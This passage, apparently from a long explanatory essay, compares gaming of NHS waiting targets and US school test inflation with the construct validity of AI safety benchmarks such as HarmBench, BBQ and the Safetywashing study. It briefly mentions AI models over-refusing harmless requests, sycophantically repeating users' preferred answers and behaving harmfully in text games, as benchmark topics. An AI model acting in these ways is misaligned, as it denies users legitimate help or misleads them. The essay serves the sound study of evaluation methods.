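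| Time waited | England 1997/98 | England 2003/04 | Scotland 1997/98 | Scotland 2003/04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 6 months | 27.1% | 18.4% | 16.0% | 17.6% |
| Over 9 months | 14.3% | 7.3% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Over 12 months | 6.5% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

Long waits became much less common in England but stayed about the same or became slightly more common in Scotland. Propper and colleagues subtract the change in Scotland from the change in England, a method called difference-in-differences, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally. The share of waits over 12 months fell by nearly five percentage points in England relative to Scotland. England also improved relative to Scotland in two other data sets, the Scottish waiting list with and without the missing patients.

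So the improvement was real, but the official figures exaggerated it. According to those figures, England had eliminated waits over 12 months by March 2003 and waits over nine months by March 2004. In the discharge records, the lowest share of patients in any quarter was 2.4% for waits over 12 months and 4.4% for waits over nine months. Those records include time when a hospital had suspended a patient from the list, for example because the patient was too ill for surgery. The official count left that time out, so the discrepancy doesn't have to mean fraud.

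Some of the improvement may also have come from extra staff. When Propper and colleagues controlled for the number of NHS staff per head of population, the estimated effect on waits over six months fell from 6.1 to 3.7 percentage points. They also couldn't separate the effect of the targets from the effects of threatening dismissal and publishing each hospital's results, because England introduced all three together. They valued the reduction in waiting beyond six months at about £58 million a year, roughly 0.1% of the NHS budget, and consider this a lower bound because it leaves out anyone who waited less than six months.

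A follow-up, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), tested for the side effects that the multitask model predicts. It found that the targets shortened the average wait by 13 days, and the longest waits by much more. Hospitals treated more planned patients, and there was no sign that they cut back on emergency care or treated people in the wrong order to meet a deadline. Quality of care didn't fall, and on some measures it rose. The only gaming it found was that hospitals took patients off the waiting list, temporarily or permanently. On the measures available, this didn't harm the patients' health.

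Such an average can hide a disaster at one clinic. Twenty-five eye patients losing their sight would hardly change national statistics on emergency admissions or length of stay.

Hospitals could also shorten official waits by adding patients to the waiting list later. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes Marques and colleagues' study of English hospital records from 2006 to 2009, just after the star ratings ended. Official waits fell drastically, but the total time patients spent waiting for specialist care did not. Patients with shorter official waits had spent longer in a "work-up" period before they joined the list. This is a good example of proxy drift because the time on the list was accurate but had become a smaller part of patients' total wait.

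### The four-hour target and patients' lives

The four-hour target was the most fiercely disputed because doctors feared it would make them rush. Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, used data from all 155 hospital trusts in England to check whether hospitals were neglecting things outside the target or making waits appear shorter than they were. They found that waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of either problem. This is hard to reconcile with the queues of ambulances and the patient survey, although a bad practice at a handful of hospitals might not show up in a comparison of 155.

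Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied whether the target affected how many patients died. By the time they wrote, the target was 95% of patients within four hours, down from 98% at the start, and missing it put money at risk as well as managers' jobs. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week had to pay about $300 for every late patient, more than twice the average $140 it received for treating a patient.

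Gruber and colleagues could not directly compare emergency waits with and without the target, because it applied to every hospital in England and no systematic data exist from before it. Instead, they used a very large spike at four hours in the graph of how long patients spent in emergency departments. They estimated what the graph would look like without the target and treated the difference as the target's effect. On this estimate, the affected patients spent 21 minutes less in the department, a reduction of 8%. Patients whose stays the target cut from over four hours to under four hours left 59 minutes sooner.

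They then compared the affected patients' outcomes with those expected without the target. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more people to hospital. Many of the extra admissions seem to have been placeholders, because these patients received hardly any treatment on the ward. Admitting a patient ended the wait counted towards the target, and government payments to hospitals for inpatients rose by about 5%. But deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among the affected patients. After a year the reduction was 3%, which is still substantial.

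The result depends on the assumption that staff didn't choose healthier patients to hurry through before the deadline. If they had, deaths would look lower among those patients whether or not the target helped. Gruber and colleagues found little difference in recorded characteristics between patients who were hurried and those who weren't, though staff may notice things that aren't recorded. They think the shorter waits saved the lives, rather than the extra admissions, because deaths fell most in groups of patients whose waits fell most. In their VoxEU summary, they call this part of the evidence strongly suggestive but not causal.

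Other studies link long waits to deaths. Medical Xpress (2022) reported on research covering more than five million patients admitted to hospital from English emergency departments. Their death rate rose steadily with waits beyond five hours. The NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation, an Australian government body, cites a 2021 review that found lower mortality after time targets were introduced, but the agency warns that most studies in this area are observational and vary in quality.

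If Gruber and colleagues are right, a spike at the target is weaker evidence of gaming than it first appears. In the ambulance data, the spike appeared alongside signs that staff had changed the times. In emergency departments, it seems to have come largely from staff working faster as the deadline approached, which probably saved some patients' lives. An outsider can't tell which of these happened from the graph alone. The emergency department target also led to both pointless admissions and fewer deaths, so finding harm doesn't rule out benefit, or the reverse.

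### Mid Staffordshire and the case for targets

Critics of targets often point to Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust. Between 2005 and 2009 many patients there received appalling care, and staff left some of them unwashed or without water. A public inquiry led by the lawyer Robert Francis concluded in 2013 that the trust had put national waiting targets, balancing its budget and becoming a "foundation trust", a status that brings more independence, ahead of acceptable care. A nurse from the emergency department told the inquiry that senior colleagues had pressed staff to falsify waiting times.

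Waiting targets were only one of the pressures on the trust, so we can't tell from Mid Staffordshire what the targets would have done on their own. The case also doesn't refute the studies that found benefits, because waits and deaths can fall across England while one hospital goes badly wrong. But patients and ministers used the published figures to judge individual hospitals, and for that purpose Mid Staffordshire and the findings on critical care are more relevant than the average effect of the targets.

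Bevan wrote his defence of the targets before the inquiry, in reply to James Gubb, who had argued that the targets distracted from underlying problems that matter to patients. Bevan declares that he had led the Commission for Health Improvement's work on the star ratings. He and Hood had also documented the gaming. He accepts that hospitals neglected what had no target, manipulated data and delayed follow-up appointments, but he calls the regime "the worst system ever invented, except for all the others". In his view, gaming shows that organisations take the targets seriously, so the targets should be kept and backed by audits and random checks.

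His main argument is a comparison with the alternatives. Wales had longer waits and, on most of the evidence, no better care. It had higher death rates from stroke, diabetes and heart disease, and in a study of four hospitals near the border, the Welsh one had the highest mortality. But one Welsh hospital is weak evidence, and Wales may have had higher death rates for reasons unrelated to targets. Later events support his case better. London School of Economics' *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services*, a document about the influence of Bevan's research, quotes a review of the four health services by the journalist Nicholas Timmins. He wrote that by 2005 the other countries had decided to follow England in adopting such targets, and that waits then fell there too.

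Bevan seems right that the targets did more good than harm for waiting times. It is less clear that they did so for the NHS as a whole, because the system measured quality of care too poorly for anyone to add up the losses. Targets also can't make up for a lack of beds and staff. In a debate that Medical Xpress (2017) reported, two defenders of the four-hour target were sure it had cut waits but acknowledged that the NHS as a whole hadn't met it since 2015, which they blamed on rising demand and full hospitals.

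England returned to public rankings in September 2025, when the government began publishing quarterly league tables of NHS trusts. The tables combine waiting times with measures of finances and care.

### How this differs from testing an AI model

The four-hour target worked as well as it did partly because waiting is bad in itself. A nurse who hurried to treat a patient before the fourth hour helped that patient, whatever the reason for hurrying. According to the London School of Economics, one lesson of Bevan's research is that strong incentives can work when a target accurately measures something important, such as waiting times, but are more problematic when the target is only a proxy, as in policing. Most headline safety evaluations for AI are proxies, because a model's refusal in a benchmark doesn't protect anyone by itself.

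Researchers could also check the NHS's claims against data from Scotland, discharge records that played no part in the targets, patient surveys and a register of deaths. Without these, they would have had only the official figures, in which waits over a year disappeared. AI evaluation has no comparison group like Scotland, since the leading developers all publish scores on much the same public benchmarks. Before a model's release, there are also no users to survey.

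In one respect, an AI model is easier to check than a hospital or ambulance service. An outside tester with access to the same version of a model can repeat the developer's questions and add others, whereas nobody can repeat an ambulance journey from 2003 to check whether it took eight minutes. If outsiders get that access, a developer that altered its results would be more likely to be caught than an ambulance service that altered its response times.

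However, a blind spot in AI testing may cause more widespread harm. When the eye hospital neglected its follow-up appointments, only its own patients suffered. An AI developer's customers may all be using the same model, so a weakness that the headline tests miss is present wherever people use it.

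## Did school test gains under accountability carry over to other tests?

American schools allow a more direct check than English hospitals, where researchers had to work out real waiting times from records kept for other purposes. Pupils in the same state, and sometimes the same pupils, take two tests of the same subject. One test is "high-stakes", meaning its results have consequences for pupils, teachers or schools, and the other is "low-stakes". Pupils who have become better readers should do better on both. If scores rise mainly on the high-stakes test, part of the gain is probably specific to that test.

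When gains on one test don't carry over to others, researchers call it score inflation. In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, the economist Brian Jacob found considerable score inflation in several states, including some with quite different testing systems. Across 26 states, gains on state tests between 2003 and 2005 averaged 0.08 standard deviations more than gains on the national test.

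That national test is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which a sample of schools takes every few years. A national panel decides what it should cover, and trained consultants, rather than class teachers, give the test. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the test can cover much more than one pupil has time for. NAEP doesn't report scores for individual pupils or schools, so teachers have little reason to prepare their classes for it.

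### Kentucky and Texas

Kentucky introduced a high-stakes state test, KIRIS, in the early 1990s. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-graders' reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS but fell slightly on NAEP. The testing researcher Daniel Koretz told Education Week (2008) that scores on the two tests should have moved more or less together because the tests were meant to measure similar skills. He and Sheila Barron had examined Kentucky's gains in *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998).

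*Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports a survey in which Kentucky teachers said they had made broad changes to their teaching as well as drilling pupils for the test. But they credited the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

The figures for Texas are more detailed. Pupils there had to pass the state test, the TAAS, to graduate from high school, and the scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Teachers gave the test to their own pupils. The state published the questions after each round, and the next year's questions looked much the same. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle".

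Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared these gains with gains on NAEP. They used effect sizes, meaning the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Changes in pass rates would have been misleading because they depend on where the pass mark is. If scores follow a bell curve and every pupil gains 0.31 standard deviations, the pass rate rises from 50% to 62% when the pass mark is at the old average, but only from 93% to 96% when it is 1.5 standard deviations below that average.

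Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders in Texas gained 0.31 standard deviations in reading on the state test and 0.13 on NAEP, so about two-fifths of the gain carried over. A gain of 0.31 standard deviations moves a pupil from the middle of the original group to ahead of 62% of it, compared with 55% for a gain of 0.13.

Even the 0.13 gain wasn't all due to Texas policy, because reading scores were rising across the country. White fourth-graders in Texas gained only 0.08 more than white fourth-graders nationally. If accountability caused all of that difference, it improved their reading by about a quarter of their gain on the state test. Black and Hispanic pupils gained even more than white pupils on the state test, as much as 0.49 in one group. But on NAEP, pupils of colour gained 0.15, no better than the national trend.

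The state test and NAEP therefore also showed different gaps between black and white pupils. By 1998 the gap on the state test was about half the size of the gap on NAEP, and it was shrinking. On NAEP, the gap in fourth-grade reading was a full standard deviation and had grown slightly. Texas's education commissioner was publicly crediting the state with closing the gap between minority and majority pupils.

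Some of the difference could have innocent causes. Texas pupils may have learned material in the state curriculum that NAEP didn't cover, and Klein and colleagues didn't compare the content of the two tests in detail. They quote the testing expert Robert Linn, who wrote that diverging trends do "not prove that NAEP is right". They also ask, reasonably, how different reading in Texas could be from reading elsewhere. The state test may also have been too easy for the best pupils, who couldn't score any higher. That would help explain the shrinking gap, but it would also have caused the state test to understate the overall gains, so it can't explain why gains were so much larger on the state test than on NAEP.

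Texas did better in maths. Fourth-graders gained between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, well above the national trend, though the state test showed still larger gains over a slightly later period. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes a dispute that these results help explain. Klein and colleagues worked at RAND, a research organisation, and published their paper two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which the governor of Texas was a candidate. Another RAND team had just praised the state's NAEP results. The two teams were asking different questions, though their papers seemed to contradict each other. The earlier team compared Texas with other states after allowing for pupils' backgrounds, while Klein and colleagues asked whether the gains on the state test also appeared on NAEP. Texas could have been doing well by national standards even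 if the gains on its own test greatly overstated the improvement.

### Twenty schools with five tests

Klein and colleagues had first become suspicious because of odd results in 20 Texas schools. In spring 1997, about 2,000 fifth-graders there took the state tests in reading and maths. A few weeks later the researchers gave them three other tests: a multiple-choice science test, a maths test with written answers, and a science test in which pupils did experiments. The table shows how closely some of the results agreed, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement).

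| Pair of tests | Correlation across pupils | Correlation across schools |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice science and hands-on science | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Multiple-choice science and written maths | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| State maths and state reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| State maths and written maths | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| State reading and multiple-choice science | 0.52 | 0.10 |

Correlations between tests are normally higher for school averages than for individual pupils' scores, because averaging removes much of the luck. This was true of the three extra tests. But a school's average on the state maths test barely predicted its average on the other maths test, even though pupils who did well on one tended to do well on the other. One explanation is that some schools drilled their pupils for the state test much harder than others. That would change schools' average state scores but leave the order of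 pupils within each school roughly the same.

The pattern for poorer schools fits this explanation. On the three extra tests, schools with more pupils on subsidised lunches did clearly worse, as they usually do, but on the state maths test, schools with many such pupils tended to outscore schools with an average number. Klein and colleagues cite other research in which teachers at low-performing schools reported more test preparation.

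Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions from these schools, which came from one part of Texas and weren't a representative sample. With only twenty schools, the true correlation behind the reported 0.02 could plausibly be as high as 0.45, though that would still be well below the correlations for the extra tests.

### Chicago

Chicago's public schools introduced an accountability policy in 1996–97 based on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a commercial exam. Scores rose substantially, but the policy might not have been the cause. In Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, Jacob points out that returning middle-class families or smaller classes could have raised the city's scores, while an influx of recent immigrants could have lowered them.

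Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, incentives and behavior*, followed individual pupils' records over time and compared scores after Chicago's accountability policy with the city's earlier trend and with changes in other large midwestern cities. Maths and reading scores rose sharply on both comparisons. But he found that the policy had not raised younger pupils' scores on a low-stakes exam run by the state of Illinois. This finding doesn't extend to older pupils, so some pupils in Chicago may have learned more.

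Jacob also examined the answers to individual questions, which suggested that the gains came from skills specific to the test and from pupils trying harder. A pupil who finishes every question because the result matters will score higher than one who gives up halfway, even if they know the same amount. Scores can therefore really rise without the school teaching more.

### How a school can raise its score

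Accountability is meant to encourage better teaching, which should raise scores on any good test of the subject. Coaching on question format mostly helps on tests that look the same. Cramming falls between the two, since pupils learn real material but may not keep it. *Cramming* (2021) studied a rule that let pupils who failed an exam retake it shortly afterwards. They scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on the retake, but only about 30% of that gain, or 0.04, remained the following year.

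Schools can also take time from subjects that don't count toward accountability. Jacob found that Chicago's teachers shifted away from science and social studies. Only a test of the neglected subjects would show the loss. A second reading test can't detect it, because the pupils may really read better.

Schools can also raise their average score by changing who takes the test. If a class of 25 averages 60 points and two pupils who would score 20 don't sit the exam, the average rises to about 63.5 without anyone learning anything. Chicago's teachers placed more pupils in special education after the policy began, and pre-emptively held some back a year. Holding weak pupils back raises the average in each grade, because its pupils are older and the weakest arrive later. It can also lower the average at each age, since pupils who repeat a year tend to progress more slowly than similar pupils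 who move up.

Threshold effects also occur in classrooms. When the published result is the share of pupils who pass, schools have a reason to concentrate on pupils near the pass mark.

Finally, staff can cheat. Jacob and Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4–5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year, and that cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. They argue that statistical analysis can help catch it. For example, a teacher who fills in the same answers on many papers leaves identical runs of answers that pupils would be unlikely to produce on their own.

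Cheating at that rate would badly distort the results of particular schools, but it can't explain gaps as large as those in Texas. If cheating raised scores by one standard deviation in 5% of classrooms, the overall average would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations. Most of the inflation probably came from methods the rules allowed.

### Gains that did carry over

The best evidence for accountability comes from No Child Left Behind, a 2002 federal law that required every state to test pupils in grades 3 to 8 each year and judge schools by the results. Some states already had such systems, so the law changed less for them and they can serve as a comparison group, as Scotland did for England.

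Fourth-grade maths scores on NAEP rose faster, relative to earlier trends, in states that were new to accountability. By 2007 the law had raised scores by an estimated 0.23 standard deviations, close to the gain of about 0.25 that small classes produced in third-grade reading in Tennessee. Coaching for the state tests probably doesn't explain the rise, because NAEP is a separate test. Maths scores also improved in eighth grade, particularly among pupils from traditionally low-achieving groups, but fourth-grade reading did not measurably improve.

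The fourth-grade maths gains also occurred among both the weakest and the strongest pupils, which is hard to reconcile with the fear that schools would focus only on pupils near the pass mark. Some schools may still have done so, but pupils further from the pass mark improved too.

Comparisons between schools are also encouraging. States set different pass marks, so some schools at risk of failing in their own state would almost certainly have passed, or failed, in another. Pressure from the law led teachers without permanent posts to work longer hours in the grades that counted. It had a neutral or positive effect on pupils' progress in low-stakes reading, maths and science exams. The science result suggests that the neglect Jacob saw in Chicago wasn't inevitable.

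It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the tests. Jacob said in a Washington Post article that the policies of those years were far from perfect, but that "focused attention gave clear targets and provided some incentives" (reproduced in part in the University of Michigan's *Jacob*, 2026). His research also suggests that schools received more money in the same period, which could have helped pupils regardless of the tests.

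Jacob's two sets of findings are compatible because accountability can improve teaching and inflate scores at the same time. The high-stakes test alone can't show how much of a gain comes from each. A gain on any published test, including an AI safety benchmark, should therefore be checked on a comparable test that nobody prepared for.

Klein and colleagues recommended that states do this periodically and called it "audit testing". The second test also needs protection. In 1998 Kentucky excluded a larger share of pupils from NAEP than in 1994, when it excluded 3.9%. NCES, the federal agency responsible for NAEP, published an analysis that used pupils' KIRIS results to estimate what the state would have scored if the share had stayed the same. An audit test also has to report results at the level where people make decisions. NAEP could show that Texas's gains were inflated, but not whether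 the scores at a particular school were.

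## Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Researchers could check Texas's reading scores against NAEP because people roughly agree on what reading is. They agree much less on what makes an AI model safe, so it is harder to say what a safety score measures. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the attribute its makers say it measures. (Psychologists use "construct" to mean an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety.) *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) explains that a model that does well on an intelligence benchmark with high construct validity is in some sense intelligent, but if the validity is low, the same score may be irrelevant or misleading.

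A test can lack construct validity for mundane reasons. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave 53 models a set of simple puzzles called bAbI. Some require directions, for example from the office to the garden. The instructions required a one-word answer, but for 52 of the 1,000 questions the correct answer was a two-step route such as "west north". A model that followed the instructions and answered "west" got no credit. On all 52 questions, 47 models scored zero, which doesn't show whether they could work out the routes.

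### How to check what a test measures

Most failures are harder to spot, so researchers compare tests with one another. Tests of the same attribute should largely agree (convergent validity), and tests of different attributes should agree less (discriminant validity). In the 20 Texas schools, the state maths test did badly on both counts, because schools' averages on it agreed closely with their averages on the state reading test but barely with those on another maths test.

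Item response theory looks inside a single test. It gives each model a number for its ability, written θ, and gives each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. In the common two-parameter version,

probability of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty passes it half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it passes 73% of the time when a is 1 and 95% of the time when a is 3. On a test of refusals, ability is how reliably a model declines harmful requests, and a difficult question is a harmful request that many models answer.

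If a single attribute drives the results, one ability score per model should be enough to predict which questions it passes, apart from luck. Suppose two models each pass half the questions. One score per model explains their results well if both fail the harder half, but not if one fails the questions about hacking and the other fails those about chemistry. Researchers test this by hiding some of the answers, fitting the formula to the rest, and checking whether two or more scores per model predict the hidden answers better than one.

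### HELM Safety and saturation

Stewart and colleagues used this method to audit whether HELM Safety measures "harmful refusal", their name for a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Four of its five datasets might plausibly measure harmful refusal, all except the bias questions in BBQ. But three of the four are saturated. Average pass rates across 81 models are between 0.92 and 0.94 on SimpleSafetyTests, Anthropic Red Team and the harmful half of XSTest.

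Small differences on a saturated test are mostly noise. If a model passes 98 of the 100 requests in SimpleSafetyTests, its pass rate on similar requests could plausibly be anywhere from about 93% to 99%. The test can't show whether that model is safer than one that passes 96.

Saturation depends on which models are tested, since a dataset that no longer separates the leading models may still separate weaker ones. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that a benchmark can be saturated without scores close to 100%, because models' scores can also bunch together lower on the scale. They cite an analysis by Akhtar and colleagues that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. Benchmarks more than five years old were saturated more often than those less than two years old (54.5% against 42.9%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

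### What HarmBench measures

The average pass rate on HarmBench, the remaining benchmark, was 0.67. Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only if both of HELM's judges gave it the top mark. Of the 398 usable questions, 199 are direct harmful requests, 99 put the request in a longer context, and 100 are requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

They judged predictions by log-loss, which penalises a forecaster for giving a low probability to what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.69. The last column of the table converts log-loss into the probability that the forecast typically gave to the real outcome.

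| Abilities per model | Log-loss on hidden answers | Typical probability of the real outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One (best version) | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three: direct, contextual, copyright | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven: one for each subject, such as cybercrime | 0.255 | 77% |

Assuming three abilities worked better than assuming one in all five random splits of the data, so one isn't enough. The audit can't determine how many attributes there really are, because three and seven do about equally well.

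The single score is still informative. Forecasting the average pass rate of 67% every time would give a log-loss of about 0.63. Accounting for one ability and for question difficulty achieves most of the reduction from 0.63 to 0.258. Models that refuse direct requests also tend to refuse contextual ones, with a correlation of 0.785 between the two abilities.

The copyright questions differ most from the other two types, with correlations of 0.451 and 0.603, probably because reciting a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training. A model that never learned a song's lyrics can't reproduce them, whether or not it would have refused. The remaining questions come fairly close to measuring one thing. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright questions, the advantage of separate abilities shrank from 0.064 to 0.015 (0.293 for one ability, 0.278 for two), although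 they used a slightly different one-ability model for this comparison.

This matters when comparing two models by one score. Suppose model A refuses every direct and contextual request but reproduces 80 of the 100 copyrighted texts. Model B reproduces none but answers 80 of the direct and contextual requests. Both pass 318 of the 398 questions and score 0.80. A copyright holder might prefer B, but nearly everyone else would consider A much safer.

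Stewart and colleagues also checked whether results depend on who built the model. They sorted models into three bands by refusal ability and compared how often OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the same band passed each question. With a single ability score, 13 questions showed a difference too large to put down to chance. When they scored the three types of question separately, only one did. This suggests that the developers' models have different strengths, which the single score blends together. But the separate scores come from the same questions, so they may instead have absorbed real differences between the developers.

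These results come from 81 models, many of them closely related, including 21 from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. Models from one developer share training methods, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. The newest models date from November 2025. Two language models assigned the grades, and their biases could affect the pattern. HarmBench's original scoring method might also give a different result.

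### Do benchmarks with the same label agree?

Desai and colleagues compared whole benchmarks by running the same 53 models on 56 of them, 17 that test abilities and 39 that test safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what the makers said they measured, which gave seven labels for the safety benchmarks: refusal, over-refusal (turning down harmless requests), detecting unsafe content, bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour. They excluded eight benchmarks because they were saturated or because the answer format had distorted the results, as with bAbI. For every pair of the remaining 48, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

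Scores on safety benchmarks with the same label often didn't correlate, whereas scores on ability benchmarks with the same label consistently did. For refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content, the correlations varied widely and were frequently close to zero or negative. A buyer who picks a model for its rank on one bias benchmark might have picked a different model if the developer had published results from another bias benchmark.

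The answers to individual questions support the same conclusion. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues predicted passes and fails in two ways, using either one ability shared by both benchmarks or a separate ability for each. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher predicted probability of passing than a randomly chosen fail. A larger improvement in AUC from using separate abilities means the two benchmarks have less in common.

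| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ability benchmarks with the same label | 0.012 | 0.011 to 0.012 |
| Safety benchmarks with the same label | 0.032 | 0.032 to 0.033 |
| Two refusal benchmarks | 0.021 | 0.021 to 0.022 |
| Two over-refusal benchmarks | 0.010 | 0.006 to 0.013 |
| One refusal and one over-refusal benchmark | 0.062 | 0.060 to 0.064 |

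These gains are small, but the gain for safety benchmarks is nearly three times that for ability benchmarks. The intervals understate the uncertainty because they show only how much the result would vary with different questions, and a different set of models might change it by more.

The last row is encouraging for benchmark design because it shows that refusal and over-refusal tests measure different things. Researchers introduced over-refusal tests to catch models that are too cautious, which refusal tests can't do. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so a refusal score is hard to interpret without an over-refusal score.

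### A bias test that behaves like a reasoning test

According to Desai and colleagues, recent commercial model releases often report accuracy on BBQ as their only bias result. The researchers tested whether this score belongs with the bias benchmarks by comparing its average absolute correlation with reasoning benchmarks to its average absolute correlation with other bias benchmarks. The correlation with reasoning benchmarks was higher by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

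As models get better at reading, their BBQ scores can rise even if their prejudices stay the same. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must choose who is strong. The correct choice is that nobody can tell, because the text doesn't include that information. A model might answer "John" because it is sexist or because it reads carelessly.

Another bias test, the fairness part of DecodingTrust, has the opposite problem. It gives models details such as a person's race, gender, age and education, asks whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year, and marks models down if their predictions differ between groups. A model that knows more about real inequality may therefore do worse. The test's scores correlated negatively with knowledge benchmarks, and it was more closely related to them than to bias benchmarks, by 0.14 (interval 0.05 to 0.24). The method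 doesn't reclassify every test, though, and OR-Bench clearly belonged with the other over-refusal tests.

A benchmark's design can affect how models rank more than its subject does. Model rankings on BBQ's gender questions were closer to those on BBQ's race questions than to those on other benchmarks' gender questions. If these benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias as general attributes, BBQ's gender rankings should have been closer to the gender rankings from other benchmarks.

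Desai and colleagues also compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, and found that the answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as the label did. When they reduced format to whether a benchmark used a language model as judge, the label no longer helped predict agreement. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because all but one of the refusal benchmarks used such a judge and none of the reasoning and comprehension benchmarks did, which makes format and subject hard to separate. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test called SGBench-mcq, ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the other refusal tests. This suggests that format matters, but it is only one benchmark, and picking the safe option from a list may simply be a different skill from declining a request.

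Weak agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove that any of them is bad, because the labels are broad and two sound benchmarks might measure different kinds of bias. Desai and colleagues acknowledge this. They also excluded tests with more than one exchange, so their results don't cover simulations of long tasks. The pattern does seem stable over time, since it held separately for models released before and after October 2024.

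### Safetywashing

An earlier paper, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), seems to contradict this finding. It found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability, so one would expect those scores to correlate with each other too.

Ren and colleagues combined each model's results on 12 ability benchmarks into one capability score, choosing the weights that best spread the models out. This score captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, reversing scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.815 between American pupils' maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two college entrance exams.

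| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Bias where the text gives the answer | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Bias where the text doesn't give the answer | −0.37 |
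| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" defines safetywashing as presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. A developer could train a larger model, report a better ETHICS score and call the model safer, even though it had only become better at answering the kind of question in the ETHICS benchmark.

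Even the choice of formula can make a safety benchmark track accuracy. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, so a well-calibrated model is correct on about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, but across chat models that score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, so nearly every more accurate model would look better calibrated. Another measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy.

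The table also shows how both findings can be true. If two benchmarks are linked only through capability, the correlation between them is roughly the product of their correlations with capability. For two bias tests, the clear BBQ questions and CrowS-Pairs, that is 0.77 × 0.29, or about 0.22. For ETHICS and sycophancy it is about −0.55. Some safety scores rise with capability, some fall and some hardly move, so a group that contains all three kinds will be only weakly correlated overall. Desai and colleagues similarly found that, in newer models, bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relationship with capability was strongly negative.

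The two teams also classified benchmarks differently. Ren and colleagues treated TruthfulQA as a safety benchmark, while Desai and colleagues treated it as a knowledge benchmark. Some of the safety scores that tracked capability in 2024 would therefore count as ability scores in the newer comparison.

BBQ has one half made up of ambiguous questions and another made up of clear ones. The two halves moved in opposite directions in 2024, and the accuracy score that Desai and colleagues tested averages them. That score may resemble a reasoning test mostly because of the clear questions. BBQ includes these as a contrast to the ambiguous ones, but Ren and colleagues complained that developers such as Google DeepMind reported the clear half as a safety result.

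Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics tend to correlate with capability, while scores on tests of how it behaves may not, but they warn against trusting such distinctions without measuring the correlation. Their exact figures are out of date because they come from models such as Llama 3, which are far weaker than those of late 2026. Their main recommendation, that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark should also publish its correlation with capability, still makes sense.

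### What the benchmarks leave out

A benchmark could perfectly measure the attribute it targets and still cover little of what people mean by safety. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only risks their makers defined in advance, using prompts or templates written for the purpose. Another 33 search for new versions of known problems, for example by generating attacks automatically. Only two look for dangers nobody had anticipated.

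Yu and colleagues also found that 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail. Two models that each fail two requests in a hundred would both score 98%, even if one wrote two insulting jokes and the other gave two sets of working instructions for a poison. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. They also suggest weighting failures by how often people make such requests in real use.

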